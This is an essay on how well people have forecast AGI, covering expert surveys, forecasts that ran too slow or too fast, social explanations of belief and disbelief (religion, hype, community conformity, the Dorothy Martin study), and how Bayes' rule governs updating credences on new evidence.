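Some researchers think both that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough and that it already exists or will within five years. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52.4% thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough. But 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five. Those last three groups make up 66% of the sample, so at least 19 of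 the 103 people must have held both views. The sample is too small to represent researchers in general.

Only 3.9% of the Cybernews respondents thought AGI was impossible, and 4.1% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said the probability of human-level machines would never reach 50%. AI researchers have no special authority on the nature of mind, but they would probably know of any obvious engineering barrier.

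### Forecasts that were too slow

Experts' past forecasts give some idea of how much to trust their dates for AGI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd, who had joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025, scored his own predictions and everyone else's. FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, in the table below, are benchmarks of very hard mathematics and programming problems.

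| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
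| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem (AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. He thinks someone who expected whatever the leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

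The mathematics forecast was the worst. The researchers were predicting when AI would solve open problems like the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI solved one of them, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and Alpöge proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude in November. The researchers' median of 2054 didn't rule out an early success, but if the chance had been the same every year, it would have implied only about a 5% chance by the end of 2026. The expert panel was closer in 2025, when its median member gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

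This error is a reason to trust researchers' dates for AGI less, but it doesn't show how far off those dates are. The results on driving and writing suggest that AI can be decades ahead of expectations in mathematics and still lag behind them elsewhere.

The errors in the table are also not separate pieces of evidence, because one wrong guess about the overall trend could make a forecaster underestimate progress in mathematics, programming and time horizons all at once. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue. He often set his forecasts halfway between that trend and the older, slower one, but the faster one continued. He also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise. When progress is steady, a benchmark score that has doubled from 2% to 4% may later double from 10% to 20%, but he had expected something like a rise from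 10% to 12%.

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue at the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Other collections of forecasts suggest the opposite. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 entries, four of them as misses. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI chief Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

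Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a famous prediction about radiology in 2016. He said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. But the number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and there is still a shortage. Following his advice would have made the shortage worse, though headcount doesn't directly test his technical claim that software would read scans better than people. Hinton had no obvious financial reason to talk down radiology. He knew deep learning extremely well, but his prediction was about a profession that was not his own.

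In March 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. The ledger lists this as a miss. In October 2025, Amodei said it had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. His original statement had no such limit, and many listeners reasonably took it to cover software in general, where the share was far lower. He was roughly right on the narrow reading but wrong on this more natural one. It is also unclear whether AI is "writing" the code if an engineer decides what a program should do and a model produces the lines. A forecast this ambiguous is poor evidence of skill, because the forecaster can pick the favourable reading afterwards.

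### What a good record on benchmarks is worth

Todd's results differ from the ledger's partly because the two cover different kinds of forecasts. Most of the forecasts Todd scored concern quantities that somebody already measured, such as test scores and revenue. The ledger lists highly publicized predictions, which tend to be extreme, so it will contain more failures than a fair sample of forecasts by the same people.

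Marking predictions as hits or misses also hides how confident people were. The ledger's only hit is the gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, credited to Yudkowsky because of his bet with Christiano. But Yudkowsky had committed only to a chance above 16%, so he hadn't predicted that it would happen.

In an earlier forecasting tournament, whether the forecasters looked too cautious or too excited also depended on which questions were scored. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that they had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

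Forecasting records also depend on whose forecasts are scored. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter about AI. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Todd's forecast for the same benchmark a year later was 32%. The group was also close on most other benchmarks, though it expected 62% on a test of hacking skills where models reached 82%. The claim that "almost everyone underestimated it" is therefore too strong, at least for benchmarks in 2025.

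Half of those 421 people expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They were right about benchmarks, but Epoch's results give a good reason to be careful about inferring that they are probably right about 2030 too. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses the word "naively" for this kind of reasoning. In Epoch's results, people who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than people who expected them later. The second group did very slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance.

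A year of accurate benchmark forecasts therefore couldn't show whose AGI date to trust, partly because people can agree about future scores but disagree about what they mean. According to Epoch, this is a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued publicly that AGI is decades away. If Erdil thinks benchmarks leave out most of what a job requires, high scores give him little reason to change his date.

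Forecasts about effects outside the laboratory test that disagreement better, and the group did worse on them. It expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. It also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. The revenue figure counts against the view that AI is impressive but not useful, since customers were paying almost twice as much as even this enthusiastic group had predicted. However, a few very successful products still fall far short of AI that can do almost any job.

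Nobody can have a record of correctly predicting AGI itself. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field lacks resolved forecasts with which to check whether its probabilities are accurate. Skill at forecasting one year ahead may not carry over to forecasting ten years ahead.

The expert panel avoids one of these problems because the Forecasting Research Institute chooses its questions before anyone knows the answers. In the spring of 2026, it asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. When the survey opened, the best model could do 1.5-hour tasks at that success rate. If that length doubled every seven months, METR's older and slower rate, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, so the experts were expecting progress to slow down. Before the survey closed,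 METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, close to the 3.4 hours the median expert had predicted for the end of the year.

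## Explaining the belief by religion, hype and community

Some critics think people expect AGI soon for social reasons and would expect it even without good evidence. Different critics blame religious habits of thought, the appeal of conspiracy theories, the financial interests of AI companies, and pressure to agree within a small community. Believers have published a great deal, including forecasts with dates, so we can check how well each explanation fits their writing.

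### Doom and salvation

The religion scholar Robert Geraci made the best-known comparison with religion in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008). He lists three features of early Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world: believers felt alienated from the world, wanted a heavenly new one, and expected to live there in purified bodies. He finds the same features in popular books about robotics and AI, especially those of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Both men are frustrated by the limits of biological bodies and minds. They expect machines to create a far better world, and people to join it by uploading their minds into computers.

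Geraci's *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) also claims that these beliefs result from Jewish and Christian ones. Similarities between the stories aren't enough to establish that. A better test would be whether the beliefs are weaker in countries where those religions have had little influence.

The pattern fits Moravec and Kurzweil well but most recent forecasts badly. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel when AI will outperform professionals at non-physical work, which people can answer without wanting a new body. Some religious features survive in the AI companies. Hanna and Bender report that Ilya Sutskever used to lead chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office when he was OpenAI's chief scientist.

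In *Engineering Prophecies* (2018), Geraci treats the religious parallels as a reason to doubt the predictions, since no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. But he concedes that Moravec and Kurzweil have better grounds than prophets do, because people can measure technological progress. He objects that their extrapolations ignore surprises and economic limits, an ordinary argument about trends whose strength doesn't depend on the religious parallels. He also wrote that Moravec's future looked hardly any closer than it had in the 1980s. That still holds for uploading minds, but no longer for machines' intellectual abilities.

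The record of failed apocalypses is the best part of the argument. Bouchard (2025), in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, suggests that apocalyptic beliefs have a success rate of "0.00%". Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, estimates the chance of success after *n* failures and no successes as 1 / (*n* + 2), so after 200 failed prophecies, the next would have about a 0.5% chance of coming true.

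However, the answer depends on which predictions belong on the list. People also described nuclear weapons in apocalyptic terms, and the weapons were real. A forecast that AI will do most office work could equally go on a list of forecasts about new technology, many of which came true.

### Dates that can always move

In the *MIT Technology Review* article *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, Heaven (2025) compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. He points to magical thinking, a search for hidden truths, a desire for transcendence, and a flexibility that lets the belief survive when the predicted dates for AGI pass.

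Believers sometimes rely on evidence that outsiders can't see, such as the parts of METR's report that Anthropic removed. But METR presented the missing evidence as a weakness of its report, whereas conspiracy theorists usually treat missing evidence as a sign that they are right.

Bouchard notes that the forecast date for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from 2030 to 2033 during 2025, and that the *AI 2027* group also postponed its forecast. Bouchard describes two ways people avoid learning from a missed date. One is to postpone it, as Musk did when he predicted for about seven years in a row that Teslas would drive themselves within roughly a year. The other is to reinterpret the prediction. In 2005, Kurzweil predicted full-immersion virtual reality by 2010. When 2010 came, he pointed to 3D television and a motion-sensing games controller and graded himself "essentially correct".

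Bouchard accepts that postponing a date can be reasonable, but sees no easy way to tell when it becomes the same mistake repeated. The answer depends partly on how confident the forecaster was originally. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived. She will always put even odds on it arriving within about seven years, so her date moves back a year every year. Ten years without AGI wouldn't greatly surprise her, since the chance of that is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35%. But if Musk was 70% confident each time, the chance of seven misses in a row was 0.3<sup>7</sup>, or about 0.02%.

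Someone can therefore keep saying "AGI in about seven years" for a decade without being clearly wrong, though she should gradually lower her 10% estimate as the years pass. Because such a forecast takes so long to prove wrong, critics have good reason to also ask for predictions about the next year or two. Believers have made many of these, and the failures described in the last section show that not all of them were safe predictions.

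Heaven's comparison would be stronger if the dates only moved later. In 2026 the *AI 2027* group moved its forecasts earlier again, citing new measurements. Critics can dispute those measurements, but one would expect people who respond to evidence to revise their forecasts in both directions.

### A story that serves companies

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, asks who benefits from talk about AGI. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* (2025) argues that it helps AI companies in several ways:

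- Investors keep paying for data centres, because the next model might be the decisive one.
- Governments support the companies or hold back from regulating them, because some other company or country might get there first.
- AGI's future benefits seem to excuse present harms. Eric Schmidt, for instance, played down the climate costs of AI on the grounds that people are bad at coordinating to solve climate change and AI has a better chance.

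AI Now thinks warnings of human extinction have much the same effect, because they also portray AI as immensely powerful. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* similarly argues that such stories distract from the harm AI systems already do.

Some of this is clearly right, since companies gain when investors expect AGI soon. But AI Now exaggerates when it says that companies constantly claim AGI is "months or weeks away". Elsewhere in the same chapter, AI Now describes the industry as boldly claiming that AGI could be as little as two years away, and Hassabis's date of 2028 or 2029 was no sooner than that.

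Financial interest also doesn't explain why people without a stake believe in near-term AGI. Goertzel and Legg were talking about AGI long before there was much money in it. A belief can also help a company without being false or having been invented for that purpose, just as the belief that smoking kills benefits the makers of nicotine patches.

Companies do not always make the boldest predictions. *Invitation for bets*, a 2026 post by Bouchard, notes that Anthropic's revenue grew 112-fold between 2023 and 2025. Another two years at that rate would bring it to $514 billion in 2027, and a few people apparently expected roughly that. The discussion of the post cites a Reuters report that Anthropic itself expected $190–200 billion in 2028. If companies were the main source of exaggerated expectations, Anthropic's own estimate would probably not be so much lower than its admirers'.

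The AI Now Institute's historical example is a better reason for doubt than the profit motive. In the 1980s, the American government spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative because it hoped for new military technology and feared Japanese competition. The programme failed to meet its own goals, although, according to the institute, it too relied on increasing computing power and data. This shows that governments can spend heavily on AI for bad reasons. But today's investors can look at years of measured improvement, so the comparison is a reason for them to check that evidence carefully rather than ignore it.

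### Agreement within a small community

Many people who work on the risks of AGI belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good. In its early days it strongly emphasized global poverty and measuring what charities achieve. Bouchard, who has followed the movement since then, thinks many members now believe in near-term AGI because people around them do. Some feel they know little about the subject but trust that the community is probably right. Bouchard has repeated a joke in which people sit in a circle telling each other ever smaller numbers.

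Selection can produce conformity even if nobody hides their doubts. People who find the arguments for near-term AGI convincing are more likely to work on AI risk. Some become senior and decide whom to hire and fund, and they may prefer people who share their concerns. After a few years, nearly everyone in the field could agree without anyone having changed their mind.

The movement publishes its critics. Bouchard's essay appeared on its own forum, where the first commenter agreed that members overestimate how close AGI is, but said that Bouchard's evidence didn't justify so much confidence. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, another post there, lists failed predictions by Yudkowsky, one of the community's most influential figures. He had predicted near-term extinction from nanotechnology, and thought that his own team had a substantial chance of building AGI before 2010. Publishing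 these posts doesn't prove that members listen to critics, but it does suggest that the community doesn't suppress doubt.

Forecasts from people outside the community are a better test of whether conformity explains the belief. In AI Impacts' surveys of published AI researchers, the median date for machines that can do every task has moved almost two decades earlier since 2016. Conformity among effective altruists could explain why their dates are earlier than other researchers', but it can't easily explain why the other researchers have moved in the same direction, unless the same hype has influenced everyone.

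### Whether the source of a belief matters

People commit the genetic fallacy when they reject a claim because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. A dream is a poor source of information about chemistry, but chemists accept the structure because experiments support it.

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, comes close to this fallacy. Thelot describes how predictions of an AI apocalypse resemble older religious ones, and concludes from the similarities that the warnings matter less for policy and are more interesting as an expression of old anxieties. But a warning that expresses an old anxiety can still be correct, because whether AI is dangerous depends on what AI systems can do and how people use them.

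A stronger version of the argument isn't a fallacy. If people would believe in near-term AGI whatever the facts were, their belief isn't evidence either way. Suppose that 95% of a community would expect AGI soon if it was near, and 90% would expect it even if it wasn't. Someone who thinks near-term AGI is 50% likely and then meets a believer from that community should raise their estimate only to 95 / (95 + 90), or about 51%.

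A member who doesn't believe would be more informative. If AGI is near, 5% of members are doubters, and if it isn't, 10% are. Meeting a doubter should lower the same undecided person's estimate that AGI is near from 50% to 5 / (5 + 10), or about 33%. In a group where almost everyone agrees, the few who disagree are worth listening to because they are less likely to have adopted their view automatically.

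Social pressure to agree is a good reason not to defer to a community's consensus, but it doesn't show that the consensus is wrong. If social pressure completely explained the belief, we would learn nothing from the fact that people hold it and would have to look at the evidence ourselves. METR's measurements would be no better or worse, because they depend on what models did and not on how many people were impressed.

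The argument also needs evidence that the belief is insensitive to the facts, and neither the resemblance to religion nor the profit motive provides it. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, says that the intense excitement about AGI makes him suspicious. His suspicion is reasonable, but people would also be excited if AGI were close, so excitement alone is weak evidence that the belief is insensitive to the facts.

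### Social causes of disbelief

Believers can explain disbelief in the same way. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing suggested that some people rejected the idea of thinking machines because they wanted to believe that humans were superior. He suspected that intellectuals were especially prone to this because they value thinking so highly. People may also have professional reasons for doubt. A researcher may have spent a career on a rival method, and a translator or programmer may not want to believe that a machine could do their job.

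These explanations have the same weakness as explanations of belief. Someone who dislikes the idea of AGI may still have noticed a real problem with it, and Bouchard's argument about slow learning would be no worse if someone with an obvious motive had made it.

The stronger test also applies to skeptics, since some might reject near-term AGI whatever happened. Bouchard's predictions show how hard this is to judge. In December 2025, Bouchard wrote that generative AI couldn't do much of practical or financial value for business customers. According to the discussion under *Invitation for bets*, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Bouchard now accepts that language models have become important in programming and some mathematical research, but says these fields suit them unusually well, and remains confident that AGI isn't near.

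That position is reasonable, because success in mathematics may not spread to other kinds of work, though an unsympathetic reader could call it a reinterpretation like Kurzweil's. Unlike someone who would doubt AGI whatever happened, Bouchard has said what would count as being wrong. The bets on offer include one that Anthropic's revenue in 2027 will be below $257 billion, and one that companies won't deploy 100,000 level-5 driverless cars in North America within three years. The stakes are small ($20 to charity in one case), so the bets don't prove much about Bouchard's confidence, but they make the predictions specific enough to be proved wrong.

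### The flood that didn't come

Critics who expect believers to ignore failed predictions often have in mind a famous study of Dorothy Martin and her followers. In 1954 Martin, who lived near Chicago, said aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December and would rescue her followers by flying saucer. The psychologist Leon Festinger and his colleagues Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined her group with several paid observers, all pretending to be believers.

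No saucer came, and early that morning Martin announced a new message that God had called off the flood because her group had spread so much light. Members who had been avoiding reporters now telephoned them with the news. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the three psychologists concluded that committed believers who have each other's support will keep believing after a prophecy fails and will try harder to convert others. The book helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions, and change something to reduce it.

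Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, compared the book with Festinger's newly opened papers and with UFO magazines from the time. The two accounts differ on almost every important point:

| | *When Prophecy Fails* | Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting before the date | Very little after a brief effort | Magazine articles, a planned book and attempts to convert teenagers |
| Role of the researchers | Mostly passive | Riecken posed as a spiritual authority, and an observer faked messages from aliens |
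| Recruiting afterwards | A sharp increase | A few days of talking to the press, but no sign of recruitment by Christmas Day |
| Belief afterwards | Firm among committed members | Martin took back the prediction, and the group broke up |

The researchers helped produce the message that made the study famous. When the saucers didn't arrive, one of them, Riecken, mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of her leading followers, went after him. Riecken asked for help with his doubts, and Laughead replied with a speech that included the words "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin, who had been in despair, brightened and began to write the message about the flood.

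Kelly concludes that the authors knew their central claims were false. But some people don't think Kelly's work completely overturns the older account, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, quoted in *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025). Cognitive dissonance also has support from laboratory experiments, so the theory doesn't depend on this one group.

But the claim that failed prophecies usually strengthen a movement is doubtful even without the new documents. A 1962 study of a Pentecostal group that had predicted a disaster found no surge in recruiting. Studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions made recruiting harder, and a Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm after its prediction failed. Scholars may have missed this pattern because groups that survive are easier to find and study than groups that collapse. Kelly re-examined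 five groups that an influential review had presented as survivors. Two had fallen apart immediately, one had lost a large share of its members, and nobody could confirm what happened to another.

Some belief did outlast the failed prophecy. Martin and the Laugheads went on believing in messages from aliens, and Martin later attracted new followers. But her followers' 24 volumes of her later teachings contain no defense of the flood prediction. Believers gave up the specific prediction and kept the general outlook that had made it seem plausible. Kelly doesn't count this as belief surviving refutation, because the absence of a flood refuted only the prophecy. By the same standard, someone who expected AGI in 2025 could reasonably give up that date and still expect AGI later.

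### A missed date in AI

Amodei's missed prediction that AI would write 90% of code is a useful comparison, although it was about programming, not AGI. He first narrowed the claim to Anthropic and some companies it worked with. Bouchard recounts that, when pressed, he narrowed it again, saying it was true on many teams but not uniformly.

This resembles what happened in Martin's group. Laughead later told a UFO magazine that perhaps it was the believers' spirits that had been lifted. Like Amodei, he replaced a failed claim with one that was harder to refute. But Amodei's new claim was still about something people could count, at least inside the company. His original forecast was too early or too broad, but unlike Martin's flood, the change it described was under way, as AI's share of programming work kept growing.

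Festinger's theory also predicts that other believers will become more certain after disappointments. During 2025 the opposite happened on Metaculus, where the expected date of AGI moved later by three years. That doesn't show that every believer responded sensibly, since many Metaculus forecasters were never strongly committed to an early date.

A harder test would come if investment in AI collapsed. Bouchard predicted in 2025 that some believers would then say AI had been on course but safety measures had held it back. Believers could prepare for that test by stating now how much they expect safety measures to delay AI.

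## How far new evidence should move a belief

People who write down what they expect can later check whether they changed their minds by the right amount. The standard tool is Bayes' rule, which relates a person's credence before seeing evidence to the credence they should have afterwards.

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. A credence of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, because the claim is then four times as likely to be false as true. In general, a credence of *p* gives odds of *p* / (1 − *p*). University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* has the theorem in this form:

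new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that in 2025 someone gave near-term AGI a 20% chance. She thought AI had a 12% chance of helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 if AGI was near, and 3% if it wasn't. Such a proof would have a likelihood ratio of 4, so it should multiply her odds by 4, from 1 to 4 (20%) to even (50%).

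A result can be surprising without being evidence that AGI is near. If she had given the proof a 3% chance whether AGI was near or far, it would have surprised her even more, but the ratio would have been 1 and her credence should not have changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. An impressive result is therefore a reason to expect AGI soon only to the extent that it would have been less likely if AGI were far away.

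### One finding, two people

Let M be the metaphysical premises for near-term AGI, and T the claim that technology gets there by 2036. Then

P(AGI by 2036) = P(M) × P(T given M)

This assumes that AGI can't arrive if M is false. Someone who thinks engineers could match human performance anyway would have to add a term for that possibility.

Anna and Ben agree about the technology, and both put P(T given M) at 0.2. But Anna is fairly sure of the metaphysical premises, and Ben doubts them. Then they learn of a finding that is four times as likely if M and T are both true as otherwise. The numbers are invented to illustrate the rule.

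| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| P(M) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Old credence in AGI by 2036 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |
| Old odds | 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 0.22 | 0.02 / 0.98 ≈ 0.020 |
| New odds (four times the old) | 0.88 | 0.082 |
| New credence | 0.88 / 1.88 ≈ 0.47 | 0.082 / 1.082 ≈ 0.08 |

Anna and Ben both multiply their odds by four, but her credence rises by 29 percentage points and his by less than six. Ben started so low that his odds are still small after quadrupling. Anna may mistake this for stubbornness.

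They also still agree about the technology, since both have raised P(T given M) from 0.2 to 0.5. P(M) has risen only from 0.9 to about 0.94 for Anna and from 0.1 to about 0.15 for Ben, so nearly all of their remaining disagreement is about the nature of mind. If Anna wants to persuade Ben, she would do better to argue about that than to show him another benchmark.

Three independent findings of this strength would move Ben to 57%. But he might dispute the factor of four. If he shares Landgrebe and Smith's view of benchmarks, for instance, he would give a high score on a new set of games a likelihood ratio of about 1, and it would not change his belief.

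Ben is consistent, but he may still be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, philosophers disagree about which starting credences are reasonable. Subjective Bayesians allow any that obey the laws of probability, while objective Bayesians also require them to be free from bias. They usually take this to mean spreading credence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. On the objective view, both Ben and Anna need good arguments for their starting values of P(M), 0.1 and 0.9.

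Starting credences even affect what a trend is evidence for. Someone who has seen a hundred ravens, all black, will probably expect the next one to be black too, but the laws of probability alone don't require this. Similarly, someone who thinks the growth in METR's time horizons has a lasting cause should become more confident with each doubling that another will follow, while someone who started out fairly sure of a fixed ceiling could reasonably think that each doubling brings the growth closer to its end.

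### Very low and very high credences

A credence of 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999, so reaching even odds takes a combined likelihood ratio of about 1,000. Ten independent findings, each twice as likely if AGI is near, would be enough, because 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends thinking in logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. One can then simply count how many times the evidence has to double the odds:

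| Starting credence | Likelihood ratio needed for even odds | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 2 |
| 2% | 49 | 5.6 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 10 |
| One in a million | 999,999 | 20 |
| 0 | No finite ratio is enough | – |

No evidence can raise a credence of zero, because updating multiplies the starting odds and any number multiplied by zero is zero. Someone who starts at zero on AGI would have to deny that it had arrived even after watching machines do every human job for years. *odds technical explanation*, a page on the forum LessWrong, therefore mentions Cromwell's rule, which reserves credences of 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and truths.

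Proofs can contain mistakes, so even a sceptic with a proof that AGI is logically impossible should allow some chance that it is wrong. Guerzhoy found a mistake in one such proof, by van Rooij and colleagues. Suppose a reader is 95% sure that a proof of this kind is sound, and would give AGI by 2036 a 20% chance if it weren't. Her credence should then be 5% × 20% = 1%. For her credence to be as low as one in a million, she would have to be 99.9995% sure that the proof had no serious mistake, including in its assumptions.

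Ten findings about AI are rarely independent, though. A better model usually raises many scores at once, so after the first high score the next few aren't surprising, whether AGI is near or not. The ratio for each later finding should therefore take the earlier ones as known. If the first finding has a ratio of 2 and each of the other nine has a ratio of only 1.1, the combined ratio is 2 × 1.1<sup>9</sup> ≈ 4.7. That moves someone from 0.1% to just under 0.5%, far short of even odds. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's results on 372 mathematics problems amount to far fewer than 372 separate reasons to expect AGI, because one model produced them all.

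Companies also announce successes more readily than failures, so people will hear about many successes even if progress is slow. When applying Bayes' rule, people should therefore use the chance of hearing such news, which differs less between fast and slow progress than the chance of the success itself.

### Why nobody should expect to be persuaded

In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Carlsmith describes how people often become much more worried about AI after trying a new model. This makes sense if the model was better than they expected. But someone who can already predict that the next model will have this effect on her should be more worried now. Carlsmith writes about the risk of catastrophe, but the same argument applies to beliefs about when AGI will arrive.

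A person's credence today should equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2036 a 20% chance and thinks there is a 40% chance that next year's models will raise this to 50%. That possibility alone contributes 0.4 × 50% = 20%, her whole present credence, so to be consistent she must expect to fall to 0% in every other case.

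Suppose someone gives AGI by 2036 a 20% chance, and thinks there is a 40% chance that the next year's evidence will raise her credence to 50%. These numbers are consistent only if a disappointing year would lower her credence to 0%, and hardly anyone thinks one such year would rule out AGI by 2036. If it would lower her credence only to 15%, her credence today should be 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 15% = 29%. Or she could keep her 20% and lower the chance of the jump to 50% from 40% to about one in seven.

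The rule still allows people to predict which direction a belief will probably move, though it is sometimes overstated as ruling this out. Carlsmith gives the example of a person who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. She will almost certainly become slightly more confident, but there is a 1% chance that her credence will fall to zero. Likewise, someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 should expect that number to shrink as the year runs out.

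People can even expect to become more confident in something that probably won't happen. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the example of a passenger in a boat on a river. The passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that a waterfall there would be big enough to kill her, so she puts her chance of dying at 8%. A mile downstream, she will pass a sign if there is no waterfall. She therefore thinks there is an 80% chance that she will see no sign and raise her estimate to 10%.

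Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that AI progress won't stall in the next two years. He gives AGI by 2036 a 25% chance if progress doesn't stall and almost none if it does, so his credence now is about 20%. As the two years pass without a stall, it should rise gradually to 25%. That would justify slightly shorter timelines after most releases, but not a jump to 60%.

Suppose someone has raised her credence in AGI by 2036 by five percentage points after each of the last five releases. If her credence was rational and the only alternative each time was a five-point fall, rises and falls were equally likely, and the chance of five rises in a row was 1 in 32. She may have been surprised five times, or she may have been ignoring what she already knew. If five friends had the same record, the run would be no less likely, because they all saw the same releases.

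Carlsmith suspects that he has made this mistake himself. He expected language models to improve quickly, but part of him was still surprised when he used them. He compares this to young men who go to war knowing that it will be terrible, but only understand what that means in the trenches. In his numerical example, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6, then still years away, will be "scary smart". She would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so her credence now should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But while GPT-6 is still far off, she underestimates how she will react to it, so she uses 20% instead of 50% and gets 18%.

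A forecaster can imagine the AI models that current trends imply for 2028, ask what she would believe if she saw them, and adopt that belief now. This works only if her later judgment will be better than her current one. For example, people who are afraid of flying will feel more certain of a crash once the plane takes off, but that is no reason to raise their estimate beforehand.

The averaging rule also limits how likely a person can think it is that a low credence will rise a long way. People should give at most a 1 in *x* chance that their credence will ever become *x* times as large. A person at 0.1% should give at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 10%. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will take over an entire profession within a few years, and that this would move her to 10%, her credence today should be at least 0.5%. The same limit applies to the doubts of people who are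 nearly certain of AGI. Someone who is 99.99% sure should give at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

Carlsmith warns against applying any of this too rigidly. Someone asked for the probability that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10<sup>50</sup>, then correct it to one in 10<sup>40</sup>. That makes the estimate ten billion times as large without any new evidence, but the change isn't unreasonable, because the first number was never a careful estimate. Many people's first number for AGI was hardly more careful. When such a number turns out to be silly, it is better to admit the mistake and drop the number than to move away from it in small steps that look respectable.

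### Moving the goalposts

People can also protect a belief by changing what it means while staying just as confident in it. Someone who predicted AGI by 2026, meaning AI that could do most paid work, might call GPT-6 Astra AGI and claim to have been right. A sceptic who once said that original proofs would be a sign of real intelligence might now say that proofs never required it.

Changing a standard can be reasonable, because a test can turn out to measure less than people thought, as early reading tests for language models did. An honest forecaster would first record whether the original prediction came true, then state the new claim with a new credence.

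Under the averaging rule, if failing a test would count against near-term AGI, then passing it must count in favour, at least a little, though the two effects can be very unequal. Suppose an AI is certain to pass some test if AGI is near, and has a 90% chance of passing even if it isn't. For someone who gives near-term AGI a 20% chance, failure would lower that to zero, while success would raise it only to about 22%. Chess was perhaps a test of this kind. People can fairly dismiss a success on these grounds if they expected the AI to pass anyway, but not if they confidently predicted failure and treated it as a sign that AGI was far off.

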